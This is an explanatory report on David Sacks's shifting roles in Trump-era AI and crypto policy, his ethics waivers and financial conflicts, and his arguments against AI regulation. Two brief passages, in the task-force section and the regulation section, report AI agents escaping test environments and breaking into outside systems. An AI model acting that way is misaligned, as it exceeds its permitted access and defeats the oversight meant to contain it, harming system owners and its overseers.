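The claim that Sacks's role grew comes mainly from Fox Business, which put "expanding AI, crypto role" in its headline about the appointment. The claim's accuracy depends on whether "role" means the subjects he covers, his legal authority or his access to the president.

PCAST can study any area of science and technology, so Sacks can now advise on subjects that fell outside his job as czar, such as quantum computing and biotechnology. He had formally held this wider remit since January 2025, but he had no council to use it with until March 2026.

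Sacks's legal authority shrank in March, when he stopped serving as special adviser and remained only co-chair. Neither post let him make rules, but several executive orders had given the special adviser tasks with deadlines and told agencies to consult him.

Sacks's access to Trump is harder to measure because it depends on Trump rather than on any order. *David Sacks is done as AI czar* (2026), a news article from the week he left, predicted that he would be much further from the center of power, since as czar he had direct access to Trump and helped shape policy. That was a reasonable guess about an adviser moving to an outside council, but it was only partly right, since Sacks was still talking to the president six months later, as Curi reported.

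### His assignments in AI policy

When Trump chose Sacks in December 2024, he said in a statement quoted by Fortune that Sacks would "guide policy for the Administration" in AI and crypto. This brief was broad and had no legal force. Executive orders later set out his specific duties.

Sacks's main AI assignment came from Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which Trump signed on 23 January 2025, the same day as the order on PCAST. It gave Sacks, Kratsios and the national security adviser 180 days to send Trump an AI Action Plan for keeping the United States dominant in the field. The three also had to review everything agencies had done under President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump had already revoked, and identify anything that stood in the way of the new policy.

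Sacks could help identify Biden-era measures to suspend or rescind, but the agency responsible for each measure had to do it, and only as far as the law allowed. He also had less formal say than his two colleagues, Kratsios and the national security adviser. They could choose which other agencies to involve in the plan, and the White House budget director had to work with Kratsios, but not Sacks, on new guidance for agencies' use of AI.

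The White House published the AI Action Plan in July 2025. It contains more than 90 proposed federal actions, including faster permits for data centers and a program to export American AI systems to allies. The plan assigned most of the actions to departments such as Commerce and Energy. It carries the names of Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, who was then acting national security adviser. Dean Ball, an adviser at OSTP, did much of the drafting. The Revolving Door Project calls Sacks and Kratsios the plan's co-authors. Sacks did have a large part in it, but that description leaves out some of the people who shared the work.

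On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome. The order left those laws in force, so Fox Business was wrong to describe it as "preempting state-level rules". Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, but an executive order only instructs the executive branch. To displace a state's AI law, Congress would have to pass a statute, or an agency would have to issue a rule using power that Congress had already given it.

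The order instead directed federal officials to pressure the states. The attorney general had to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department had to list the laws it found most objectionable. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state rules about what AI models may output.

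Sacks's role in nearly all of this was to advise on decisions that others made. The Justice Department's task force was to confer with him and other White House advisers about which laws to challenge, and Commerce had to consult him on its list. His one direct responsibility, shared with Kratsios, was to write a proposal for a federal law that would override conflicting state AI laws.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Sacks, who thought differing state rules would slow American companies down, kept pushing for federal preemption after the vote.

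The legislative proposal appeared in March 2026 as a national policy framework for AI, a set of non-binding recommendations to Congress. Sacks presented it as an answer to public worries about what he called the "4 Cs": child safety, communities, creators and censorship. Under the framework, Congress would set one national standard, but states could still enforce general laws that protect children.

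The Revolving Door Project objected to his claim that the framework left states room to protect minors from chatbots, arguing that the framework also encourages Congress to penalize states for passing new laws that might do so. That is a fair point about future laws, although general laws can still cover a good deal of harm done with a new product.

On 26 March, as he was leaving the White House, Sacks told Bloomberg Television that Congress had given the framework "a very good reception" and could pass a bipartisan bill within months, according to Bloomberg Government. That timetable was too optimistic, as the administration's new task force was still planning in October to review existing law and consider what Congress might do.

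### His assignments in crypto policy

Sacks had his clearest formal authority in crypto. Executive Order 14178, also signed on 23 January 2025, created the President's Working Group on Digital Asset Markets and made the special adviser its chair. The order names only one chair, although the Revolving Door Project calls Sacks a co-chair. The other members included the treasury secretary, the attorney general and the heads of the two main market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

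Agencies had to list their existing rules on digital assets and recommend which to keep, change or drop. The working group had 180 days to turn these recommendations into proposals for regulation and legislation, and it published its report at the end of July 2025. In the same order, Trump banned federal agencies from creating a central bank digital currency (a digital dollar issued by the Federal Reserve), which left Sacks's group nothing to decide on that subject.

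As chair, Sacks could set the pace and shape the recommendations, but he could not give the SEC orders. The SEC's own leaders ended several investigations of crypto companies. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, led the effort to gut the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had also pursued the industry. Sacks called this effort his "personal favorite" of the administration's measures, which shows that he supported it but not that he took part in it.

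In March 2025 Trump created a Strategic Bitcoin Reserve, ordering the Treasury to keep bitcoin that the government had seized in criminal and civil cases instead of selling it. Sacks estimated at the time that the government held about 200,000 bitcoin. A separate stockpile would hold other seized digital assets. The order allowed the Treasury and Commerce Departments to look for ways to acquire more bitcoin at no extra cost to taxpayers.

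Sacks promoted the reserve in public, and agencies were to report their holdings to his working group, but the Treasury was responsible for running it. The Revolving Door Project argues that the reserve helps only crypto investors and leaves taxpayers exposed if bitcoin falls. Taxpayers bear that risk even if the government buys no more bitcoin, because it gives up the money it could have made by selling. Investors also benefit from knowing that a large holder does not plan to sell. Supporters reply that the government would have lost money by selling earlier, which is true of past sales but is weak evidence of future prices.

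**The GENIUS Act.** A stablecoin is a crypto token designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Its issuer normally holds dollars or safe assets, such as short-term government debt, so that customers can exchange each token for a dollar. If the issuer does not have enough of these, many customers may try to cash out at once and the token can collapse.

The GENIUS Act, which Trump signed in July 2025, set the first federal rules for stablecoins used in payments. Issuers must back every token in full with approved assets, publish details of their reserves each month and follow anti-money-laundering laws. They cannot pay interest to holders. Federal regulators supervise the larger issuers, while smaller ones can choose state supervision if the state's rules are similar enough to the federal rules.

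Sandmark's *David Sacks Steps Down as Trump's AI, Crypto Czar* (2026) credits Sacks with overseeing early work on the Act. He was an important advocate for the White House and campaigned for crypto legislation alongside the Republican chairmen of the four congressional committees that handle it. But Senator Bill Hagerty of Tennessee sponsored the bill, which became law with votes from both parties.

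Sacks called the Act a "massive win". Americans for Financial Reform, a consumer group, argued in comments quoted by the Revolving Door Project that the Act's safeguards against money laundering were too weak and that it would make the financial system less stable. Full backing makes a run on a stablecoin less likely, but one can still happen if holders doubt that the assets exist.

The GENIUS Act did not settle the bigger question of which crypto tokens are securities, like company shares, and which are commodities, like gold. The answer determines whether the SEC or the CFTC oversees trading in them. In July 2025, the House voted 294 to 134 to pass a market-structure bill, the CLARITY Act, to address this. It would give the CFTC much of the authority over trading in tokens that are not securities, as the crypto industry had wanted.

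The bill then slowed in the Senate, where two committees share jurisdiction over crypto. The Agriculture Committee approved its part in January 2026, but the Banking Committee postponed its vote after the crypto exchange Coinbase withdrew its support. Banks and crypto companies were fighting over whether exchanges could pay customers rewards for holding stablecoins. Banks feared that such rewards would draw away deposits and in effect get around the GENIUS Act's ban on interest. The Senate had still not passed the bill when Sacks left in March, which made it the least finished of his main crypto projects.

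### Who took over his duties

The table compares Sacks's assignments as special adviser with what he can do as co-chair. Even when he was special adviser, other officials had authority over many of the decisions.

| Subject | Duty as special adviser | Power as PCAST co-chair | Who else had the work or took it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan | Help write it and review Biden-era measures | Ask the council to study its results | Kratsios and the agencies |
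| State AI laws | Advise on lawsuits and on Commerce's list | Recommend policy | Justice and Commerce; Ryan Baasch on preemption |
| Federal AI bill | Draft a proposal with Kratsios | Recommend legislation | Kratsios; Sriram Krishnan until mid-2026; Baasch |
| Crypto working group | Chair it | Study crypto's effects on the economy | The chair belongs to the special adviser |
| Bitcoin reserve | Receive agencies' accounts through the working group | Recommend policy | Treasury, which already ran it |
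| Crypto legislation | Promote it for the White House | Recommend legislation | Patrick Witt, who already led talks on the market-structure bill |

In AI, the handover was fairly clear. Krishnan, an investor who had been a senior AI policy adviser under Sacks, took a job at the National Economic Council, the White House office that coordinates economic policy. Ben's Bites' *Inside David Sacks' new role shaping Trump's AI agenda* summarized the Axios report on that move. Krishnan planned to leave by the end of June. Baasch, another official at the council, then became the main person continuing their work inside the White House, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). He had already worked with both men to influence Congress on AI and push to preempt state laws.

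These people agreed with Sacks, so his departure did not immediately remove his ideas from the White House. But Baasch, a staff member with much less public standing than Sacks, was competing with cabinet secretaries for influence by June.

It was less clear who would take over the crypto work. Witt ran the White House's advisory council on digital assets and was hosting talks between banks and crypto companies before Sacks left, so he was well placed to continue with the market-structure bill. But this did not make him chair of the working group, because the order gives that position to the special adviser. Jay Clayton, whom the press now calls the AI czar, knows crypto from chairing the SEC in Trump's first term, but his new task force deals with AI.

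Losing the chair may have mattered less by March 2026 than it would have a year earlier, because Sacks had already done much of the work the position was created for. The working group had published its main report, and the remaining decisions lay with Congress and the regulators.

### AI policy from March to September 2026

When Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026, Sacks no longer held a post that gave him a part in drafting such orders, and his role as co-chair did not require the White House to consult him. Any influence he had on the order would have come through personal contacts or an informal request for advice.

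Sixteen days later, Axios described an AI team that was "taking shape on the fly" and reported that Sacks was stepping back from day-to-day involvement. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was the most prominent figure at the time. He had just imposed export controls on the AI company Anthropic, in a letter that led to the takedown of its Fable and Mythos models. Axios judged that the controls in effect created a licensing system, which could later extend to other AI companies.

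This is some of the best evidence that Sacks no longer set the direction of policy. Requiring a company to get the government's permission is much stricter than the light regulation he was urging on Trump. The evidence is not conclusive, because Sacks had quarreled publicly with Anthropic and may have been less troubled by a measure aimed at that company. But Lutnick's department had the power to impose the measure, while PCAST could only have recommended it.

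Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was also gaining influence. Amazon took its safety concerns about Anthropic to him, and he worried about what Mythos could do to the financial system. Susie Wiles, then Trump's chief of staff, listened to him and helped reopen communication with Anthropic. Bessent's growing role annoyed Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who thought the Treasury had become too involved. Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was moving too slowly, and neither side needed Sacks to settle the dispute.

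How far Wiles took charge is less certain. The Information, in *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*, called her the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for the eight months before she left in November, which would mean she started at about the time Sacks gave up his job. But in June, Axios wrote that she was not usually involved in day-to-day AI policy. Both accounts can be right if she mostly assigned work and settled disputes between departments, leaving the details to others. In that case, she took over some of the czar's coordinating work without the title.

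Sacks could still speak to Trump directly, which may help explain why policy did not move steadily toward regulation after he left. On 19 September Trump announced that he wanted an "AI Force" and a new czar, and attacked Democrats for "going straight at AI". Curi reported that the idea surprised Trump's advisers. The plan suited Sacks's side of the argument, but there is no sign that he suggested it, and Trump had his own reasons to defend an investment boom he often took credit for.

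Several people on Curi's list of possible czars had connections to Sacks, including Krishnan, who had worked for him, and Chamath Palihapitiya, one of his co-hosts on *All-In*. Neither got the job. Curi noted that private investments could be a problem for industry candidates and might lead Trump to pick someone already in government, which he did.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and put four officials in charge, with Clayton as chair. The others are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and government personnel director Scott Kupor. The Wall Street Journal reported that Clayton would in effect be AI czar, and two days after the announcement Curi (2026) called him that in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*.

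Sacks is a member of Trump's AI task force but not one of its leaders. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, lists him among the wider membership with the vice president, the defense secretary and the treasury secretary. The task force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

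The task force is in some ways as weak as PCAST. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no budget and no authority from Congress. Its job is to coordinate federal policy and meet with companies, consumers, religious groups and others. But each of its four leaders runs an agency or a large office with its own powers. Ferguson, for example, had opened an FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI testing organization METR over AI agents that escaped their test environments, and he can still investigate companies if the group fails to agree. Sacks runs no agency and can only try to persuade others.

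The four leaders are not hostile to his views. Michael, like Sacks, worries that new regulation could slow model development or reduce competition. Kupor was the first employee of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen sits on PCAST. Kupor told Curi that the worst course would be to base regulation on "a static set of knowledge", since the technology changes quickly. He preferred outside audits and reports to company boards, and thought that different agencies might end up regulating AI in their own fields.

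Clayton told the Journal that "The risk of not being first is high", in an interview summarized in The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Sacks would probably agree. But Clayton also expected oversight to develop through discussion, as it had in finance, where firms worked out risk models with the Federal Reserve and the SEC. Banks face a good deal of supervision under that arrangement, so the comparison allows for more government involvement than Sacks might like.

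Bessent and Wiles had been privately encouraging some oversight. They supported a voluntary process in which the Commerce Department reviews new models. The process developed after Sacks left the White House, and by October it had covered leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The balance shifted again on 6 November, when Trump replaced Wiles with Stephen Miller (Pantazi, Caputo and Walker, 2026, *Trump replaces chief of staff Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller*). Trump had told the task force to report to him and to his chief of staff, so it presumably now reports to Miller as well. Sacks's side lost an opponent in Wiles, but Miller is not necessarily an ally. He favors a harder line on the Iran war, which Sacks had wanted the United States to leave, though that disagreement does not show what either man would do about AI.

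### Whether Sacks gained or lost ground

Sacks arguably gained from the change. He can advise on more subjects without having to run a working group or negotiate with agencies, and a council of technology executives gives his recommendations more weight. The Revolving Door Project argued soon after he left that his influence was "as powerful as ever" and that the new post made it more formal. His seat on the Super Intelligence Force partly supports this, since Trump could easily have left a former adviser out. Sacks also has allies in the White House and among the task force's leaders.

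But much of this was already true when he was czar. Trump listened to him, he was already co-chair, and the orders also let him take part in decisions. The Revolving Door Project made its case before Lutnick's export controls and before Trump chose Clayton. It also campaigns against Sacks, which gives it a reason to present him as powerful. Sacks can easily get too much credit when the administration does something he likes, because Trump, Michael and Kupor favor light regulation for their own reasons and might have acted the same way without him.

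The case that he lost influence is stronger. Other officials took over his work on AI, and the government began to scrutinize AI models more closely than he seems to have wanted. When Trump set up a body to coordinate AI policy, he chose four people who still had government jobs to lead it. Trump also continued to assign work to the other co-chair, Kratsios, through presidential orders. Stan reported that the 29 September order, which told agencies to say "super intelligence", gave Kratsios 60 days to make a submission to Congress.

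Sacks probably lost more influence in crypto than in AI. In AI, he sits on the task force and co-chairs a council whose founding order names the technology as a priority. In crypto, he used to chair a group that included the treasury secretary and the main market regulators. The council he now co-chairs can take up crypto only as part of a much broader remit, so his remaining influence there depends on whether Trump, Congress or the regulators choose to consult him.

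## His investments and the conflict-of-interest rules

Federal criminal law normally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. Sacks stayed a partner at Craft Ventures while he was AI and crypto czar, so the White House gave him two waivers in 2025, one for crypto and one for AI. He sold many investments, but he and Craft kept stakes in hundreds of technology companies. The White House does not appear to have published a waiver for his work as co-chair of PCAST, although the law makes a waiver easier to justify for a council member than for a czar.

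### The criminal rule and its waivers

Section 208 of the federal criminal code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, bars an executive branch official from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter if he knows he has a financial interest in it. Giving advice or making a recommendation counts as taking part. The law treats the interests of his spouse, minor children and general partners as his own, along with those of any organization where he is an officer, partner or employee. Craft's investments therefore count as Sacks's, even where he has none of his own money in them. Special government employees are subject to the same rule. The maximum penalty is a year in prison, or five years for a willful violation.

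The conflict-of-interest rules apply only to a "particular matter", which Chan Robles' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* defines as one focused on specific people or companies, or on an identifiable class of them, such as an industry. A rule for stablecoin issuers would qualify, but a national plan to improve science teaching would not. The matter must also have a direct and predictable effect on the official's financial interest. The size of the gain or loss makes no difference at this stage.

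An official with a conflict can sell the investment, stay out of the matter or get a waiver. Two kinds of individual waiver are relevant to Sacks:

- **A small-interest waiver** is open to any official. He must disclose the interest fully and receive a written finding, in advance, that it is "not so substantial" that it would be likely to affect the integrity of his work.
- **An advisory-committee waiver** is open only to special government employees who serve on a federal advisory committee, or whom the government is considering for one. Whoever appoints the member must review his financial report and certify that the need for his services outweighs the potential conflict.

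The second test is easier for a rich investor to pass because it doesn't require a finding that his holdings are small. According to Chan Robles' *5 C.F.R. Subpart C—Individual Waivers*, the official deciding on an advisory-committee waiver should consider the value of the investment along with other factors, such as how unusual the member's qualifications are and how hard it would be to find someone equally qualified without the conflict.

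When Trump chose Sacks in December 2024, Fortune reported that as a special government employee he would not have to divest or publicly disclose his assets, though conflict-of-interest rules would still apply. As AI and crypto czar, Sacks was White House staff, so he needed the waivers available for small financial interests.

### The crypto waiver

White House counsel David Warrington signed the crypto waiver on 5 March 2025. Weiss (2025) reported in *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* that Sacks and Craft had by then sold more than $200 million in crypto investments, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks. The Daily Hodl (2025) reported in *David Sacks and Craft Ventures Sell $200,000,000 Worth of Crypto-Related Investments* that he was also giving up his interests in about 90 venture funds.

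Sacks made most of the sales before he started the job, but he was still "in the process of divesting" three holdings on the date of the waiver, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) posted. NBC New York carried a report that the sales took place before he started, which was not true of those three holdings.

The remaining holdings were mostly shares in private crypto companies, held through Craft. These shares are hard to sell because they do not trade on an exchange, and the waiver put them at under 3.8 percent of Sacks's total investment assets. The Lever, an investigative news site, reported in *Trump’s Crypto-Invested AI Czar Cleared to Oversee Crypto* that crypto made up 3.7 percent of Craft's assets and that the firm's stake in BitGo, which stores digital assets for large investors, was 2.4 percent of the fund. Warren noted that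 Sacks also had money in a fund tracking the S&P 500 and in a venture investing platform, either of which might hold digital assets.

Warrington acknowledged that Sacks could affect the value of these investments but reasoned that they were too small a part of his wealth to influence his work. But a small share of a large fortune can still be a lot of money. For example, 3.8 percent of $500 million is $19 million. Under the regulations, officials are supposed to consider the dollar value as well as the share. Warren asked for the total value of Sacks's assets because the public had no way to calculate that dollar value.

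The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* called Sacks's waiver "blanket", which is slightly too strong. The sentence the article quotes covers "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". This let Sacks work on rules for all crypto companies, including those Craft had invested in, but would not by itself have let him help decide whether the SEC should drop a case against one of them.

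The waiver's timing is harder to defend. Trump had appointed Sacks chairman of the crypto working group on 23 January, six weeks before Warrington signed it. The law requires a waiver in advance, so this one could not cover anything Sacks had already done. He may not have needed a waiver for those weeks if he had worked only on very broad policy, but the working group dealt with a single industry.

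Warren also wrote to Sacks on 6 March, in a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, about his crypto holdings and administration actions that she said were raising the price of certain tokens. He had not replied by the time she wrote to the Office of Government Ethics two months later. Trump had fired that office's Senate-confirmed director a month before the waiver. The White House had to consult the office about the waiver but made the final decision itself. Warren asked when the consultation took place, what the office recommended and whether Sacks had finished his remaining sales.

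A temporary adviser had received such a waiver before. President Biden's counsel, Remus, issued one on Biden's first day in office to Andrew Slavitt, his senior adviser on COVID, under the same clause and with the same finding that the interests were "not so substantial" (Remus, 2021, *Limited Waiver Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 208(b)(1)*). Slavitt, however, did not chair a group that was rewriting the rules for an industry in which his own firm was a major investor.

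### The AI waiver

The public learned of the AI waiver on 13 June 2025, when the White House posted it online. Axios (2025) reported that Sacks was apparently selling his holdings in companies that build the main AI models and in "hyperscalers", which run the largest data centers. It gave xAI and Meta as examples. The New York Times later dated both waivers to March, so the White House seems to have granted this one more than two months before posting it.

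As with crypto, the White House said Sacks's remaining AI investments were too small to compromise his work. But it is much harder to say which companies count as AI investments. Sacks sold stakes in companies that make AI models and companies that supply the computing power, but kept many in software companies that build products on those models. His spokesperson said the Office of Government Ethics had told Sacks to sell some types of AI company and not others, according to TechCrunch's *New report examines how David Sacks might profit from Trump administration role*.

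That distinction makes some sense, because a decision about export controls or model licensing would affect xAI directly, while it might barely affect a company that makes accounting software with an AI feature. But some software companies depend almost entirely on AI, and cheaper models and fewer rules could matter as much to them as to the companies in which Sacks sold his stakes.

Kathleen Clark, a law professor at Washington University who specializes in government ethics, reviewed the crypto waiver. "This is graft," she told TechCrunch for *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*, and she accused the White House lawyer of doing Trump's bidding. Clark was criticizing the arrangement as a whole and did not identify a decision that Sacks made to enrich himself. A valid waiver would protect him from prosecution for work within its terms.

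### The New York Times investigation

On 30 November 2025 the Times published *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends*, the most detailed account of his holdings so far. Its five reporters counted 708 technology investments in his financial disclosures, including at least 449 in companies with ties to AI. Gizmodo noted that the filings labeled 438 investments as software or hardware, even though the companies promoted their AI products.

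These numbers support the claim that his AI interests were much wider than the word "divested" suggested. They are weaker evidence of how much he stood to gain, because they don't measure the value of each stake, and he held most of them through Craft, so his own share of many could be tiny. "Ties to AI" is also a loose test, since nearly every software company was advertising some use of AI by late 2025. But if AI policy now affects most of the technology industry, an adviser with 708 technology investments has a conflict of interest in almost every decision he advises on.

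According to TechCrunch's summary, the Times also reported that his podcast, *All-In*, had asked sponsors for $1 million for access to a private reception at the July 2025 forum where Trump presented the AI Action Plan. Chief of staff Susie Wiles reportedly stepped in to stop the podcast from being the only host. If this is right, the waivers are irrelevant to it, since they covered his investments and not the sale of access to an event about government policy.

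Sacks called the article a "nothing burger" and said that the reporters had strung together anecdotes that did not support the headline. His spokesperson said that the conflict-of-interest story was false, that he had followed the rules for special government employees and that the job had cost him money. The last claim is plausible, because he had to sell crypto and AI holdings during a boom, and special government employees cannot use the tax deferral that regular officials get when they sell investments to comply with ethics rules. Even if the job did cost him money, that does not resolve the question about the stakes he kept.

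AFP's *David Sacks* (2025) reported that several technology executives defended him, including Marc Benioff of Salesforce and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wrote "I am grateful we have him". Fortune (2025) described a wider group of Silicon Valley supporters. Their praise is weak evidence about conflicts of interest because they run companies that gain from the policies in question.

A better defense is that the government needs people who understand the industry. Sacks said in December 2024 that he wanted to spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley "staying on the cutting edge", and the White House told the Times that his insight was valuable to the president's technology agenda. Someone who has never funded or run a software company may well write bad rules for one, and AI changes so quickly that knowledge from even two years ago can mislead. This is a good argument for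 asking investors for advice, but a less persuasive one for letting them keep their investments while they draft the policy, since Sacks would have known just as much about start-ups after selling his shares in them.

Public Citizen's *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve* called for his resignation. Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury had already proposed changing the law. According to Senator Warren's office (2025), their bill would have:

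- required the Office of Government Ethics to agree to his waivers;
- made his financial disclosure public;
- kept him out of more matters that affected his investments.

The Revolving Door Project went further in 2026, arguing that temporary employees are supposed to have narrow jobs, while Sacks influenced policy at every agency that dealt with technology. This is a fair criticism of the appointment, but it is based on custom and does not show that he broke section 208. In July the group also connected his work on a 2025 deal to sell the United Arab Emirates up to 500,000 AI chips with his investment in the company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. The group does not say how large the investment was or whether he still held it when he negotiated the deal, so the charge is a reason to ask for his records but does not prove a conflict.

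According to Kaloi (2026), in *Wall Street Journal Reports Officials Researched David Sacks*, the newspaper reported in September 2026 that Trump officials had "privately researched" whether Sacks could profit from blocking AI regulation. The research could have come from honest concern or from a rival looking for something to use against him. Either way, it makes the issue harder to dismiss as a complaint from Democrats and campaign groups.

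### What changed in March 2026

Sacks gave up the czar post but not his venture firm, Craft. Hashim (2026) found in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm* that Craft's president, Mark Woolway, and its chief operating officer, Brian Murray, are two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action, a group that campaigns against AI regulation. Section 208 does not forbid this, because it covers an official's work in government, not his colleagues' political activity.

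Whether the section still applies to Sacks depends on his employment status, which the White House has not made clear.

| Possible status | Does section 208 apply? | Possible waiver | Financial disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular federal employee | Yes | Small-interest | Public, if the job is senior enough |
| Special government employee on the White House staff | Yes | Small-interest | Usually confidential |
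| Special government employee serving on PCAST | Yes | Small-interest or advisory-committee | Usually confidential |
| Representative of an outside group, or no federal job | No | None needed | None under these rules |

The third possibility seems the most likely, because it is the usual status for people who join an advisory committee for their own expertise. A representative speaks for a group, such as an industry or a labor union, and is expected to favor it. Representative status would be strange for a co-chair whose seat originally came with a White House job.

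Sacks's 2025 waivers probably do not cover his work as co-chair. Warrington issued them for Sacks's work as special adviser, after judging how his investments might affect that job. If Sacks now serves under a new appointment, the official responsible for it should make a new decision. His investments have also changed since the waivers were issued. Craft left BitGo in 2026, for example, and may have bought into other companies. These changes weaken an argument the White House might make, that the old findings still hold because he is advising the same president on many of the same subjects.

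Section 208 requires the government to release a copy of either kind of waiver on request, though it can withhold some details. A waiver could therefore exist without appearing on the White House website. Sacks also would not need one until the council took up a matter that could affect his investments.

### A recommendation on AI coding tools

Suppose PCAST considers advising every federal agency to buy AI coding tools for its programmers, and Sacks, as co-chair, wants to lead the discussion. Craft has invested in Replit, a start-up that makes such a tool, according to the Revolving Door Project's July profile.

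The proposal is probably a particular matter, because it focuses on one identifiable class of companies. A more general recommendation that Americans use AI more probably would not be. If the council advised the Pentagon to buy Replit's product, the matter would involve a specific company, and even a waiver as broad as Sacks's 2025 crypto waiver would not cover it.

Sacks could argue that the effect on Replit is too uncertain, since PCAST only gives advice and an agency might ignore it or buy from a competitor. That argument has some merit if nobody plans to act on a report, but it is weaker if the White House has already said it will follow the council's advice. Congress also created a special waiver for advisory committee members, which would be pointless if advice could never cause a conflict.

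If Sacks is a special government employee on the council, he would then need to stay out of the discussion or get a waiver. An exemption in the regulations lets committee members work on industry-wide matters that affect their outside employer, unless they affect the employer in some special way. It does not cover a member's stock in that employer, so it would probably not cover Sacks's own financial share in Craft and its funds. Another exemption, for small holdings in publicly traded companies, would not apply to a private start-up.

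An advisory-committee waiver would be fairly easy to write. The White House could say that Sacks knows the software market unusually well and that the council needs him, without claiming that his Replit stake is trivial. If he were a regular employee, he could get only a small-interest waiver, and the White House would have to claim that the stake is trivial. If he were a representative or a private citizen, he could lead the discussion without a waiver.

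Sacks would most likely list the investment on a confidential form that ethics officials review. Section 208 would not require him to disclose it at the public meeting, so readers of the council's report might never know about it. The simplest solution would be for Kratsios to lead that part of the work and for Sacks to stay out of it, including the choice of who drafts the recommendation.

### The other members' companies

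The same problem is larger for the rest of the council. The Revolving Door Project counts 12 of the 13 members named in March 2026 as industry executives or venture capitalists with significant investments in AI. If the members are special government employees, Jensen Huang could not simply rely on the exemption for outside employers when the council discusses AI chips, because he owns a great deal of Nvidia stock. Mark Zuckerberg's stake in Meta would create the same difficulty if the council recommended rules for AI models.

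Recusal works when one or two members have a conflict. If 12 of 13 had to recuse themselves, the council could not do much work on AI. The White House would therefore have to issue waivers widely, keep the council's advice very general or treat the members as representatives of their industry. The public could at least request the waivers. In each one, the White House would also have to explain why the government needed that particular executive, when many university scientists know the subject and own no comparable stake in it.

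## His arguments about AI regulation and competition with China

David Sacks opposes most new regulation of AI developers. He argues that heavy rules would make the United States lose its short lead over China, and that Anthropic wants rules that would hurt smaller competitors. He also says that companies worried about their own models can slow down without the government's permission, and that one national standard would be better than 50 state laws.

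These arguments are stronger against a slow federal approval process than against regulation in general. His trust in developers also looks less justified after the summer of 2026, when AI agents from several leading companies broke into outside systems during tests.

### The race with China

In June 2026 Sacks said the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China in AI and could lose that lead by overregulating, Moriarty reported. The argument rests on four claims:

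- The country that leads in AI will gain a large economic and military advantage.
- The American lead is short enough to lose.
- Regulation would slow American developers down.
- China would not slow its own developers to match.

His opponents mostly accept the first claim. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and the person Sacks argues with most, also wants the United States to stay ahead of China.

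The second claim is harder to check. A lead in months usually measures how long ago the best American models could do what the best Chinese ones can do now, and it varies by task. In June 2025 Sacks had put Chinese models three to six months behind, according to Reuters. By his own estimates, the lead grew during a year in which California and New York passed laws on frontier AI. That doesn't support the idea that regulation has been eroding the lead. But two rough guesses can't show that the laws did no harm, and Sacks could fairly reply that the laws mostly require companies to disclose information.

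If China is catching up, there are explanations other than American regulation. Marcus, in *An open letter to David Sacks*, agreed that the gap was closing but denied that regulation was the cause. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026) that an unnamed US official mainly blamed distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, protecting American models from copying might do more to preserve the American lead than light regulation.

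Sacks made the third claim most vividly in August 2026, when he called a proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait for driving licenses. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he predicted long queues for testing and approval. The strength of his argument depends largely on how long the wait would be. If a federal tester took 30 days over each new model, the public would get each model a month later, but the company could train the next one in the meantime, so its research might hardly slow. Sacks would have a much stronger case if the wait grew to six months, or if developers had to stop training until they had an answer.

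Kahn disputes the fourth claim, noting that China already has stricter rules than the United States on data labeling and on identifying AI-generated content. This only partly answers Sacks, because those rules deal with content and he is worried about tests that could hold up a whole model. Kahn's better example is that the United States won the Cold War while regulating nuclear material fairly strictly.

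Sacks also worries that public pessimism about AI could make America "lose the AI race," a warning Bove (2026) reported in January. This worry helps explain why he attacks people who talk about AI's dangers as well as the rules they propose.

### Selling American chips abroad

Sacks's support for chip exports is hard to reconcile with his worry that the U.S. lead over China is narrow, because selling the best chips to a rival gives away part of the U.S. advantage in hardware. Developers train AI models on specialized chips, and hardware is probably where the United States is furthest ahead. When Sacks gave his estimate of the lead in June 2025, the White House added that Chinese chips were one to two years behind.

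Sacks argues that the United States wins if the rest of the world builds on American technology. A country that fills its data centers with Nvidia chips will train its engineers on Nvidia's programming tools, and local companies will write software that runs best on those chips. Switching later is expensive, so the country will probably buy American again. Washington also gains some leverage, because it can attach security conditions to the sales. If it blocks them, the buyer may turn to Huawei, the Chinese technology company, which can then spend the money on developing better chips.

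When Sacks and his allies talk about spreading American standards, they mainly mean these technical habits. They don't mean American rules on safety or free speech, since a government can use Nvidia chips under any laws it likes.

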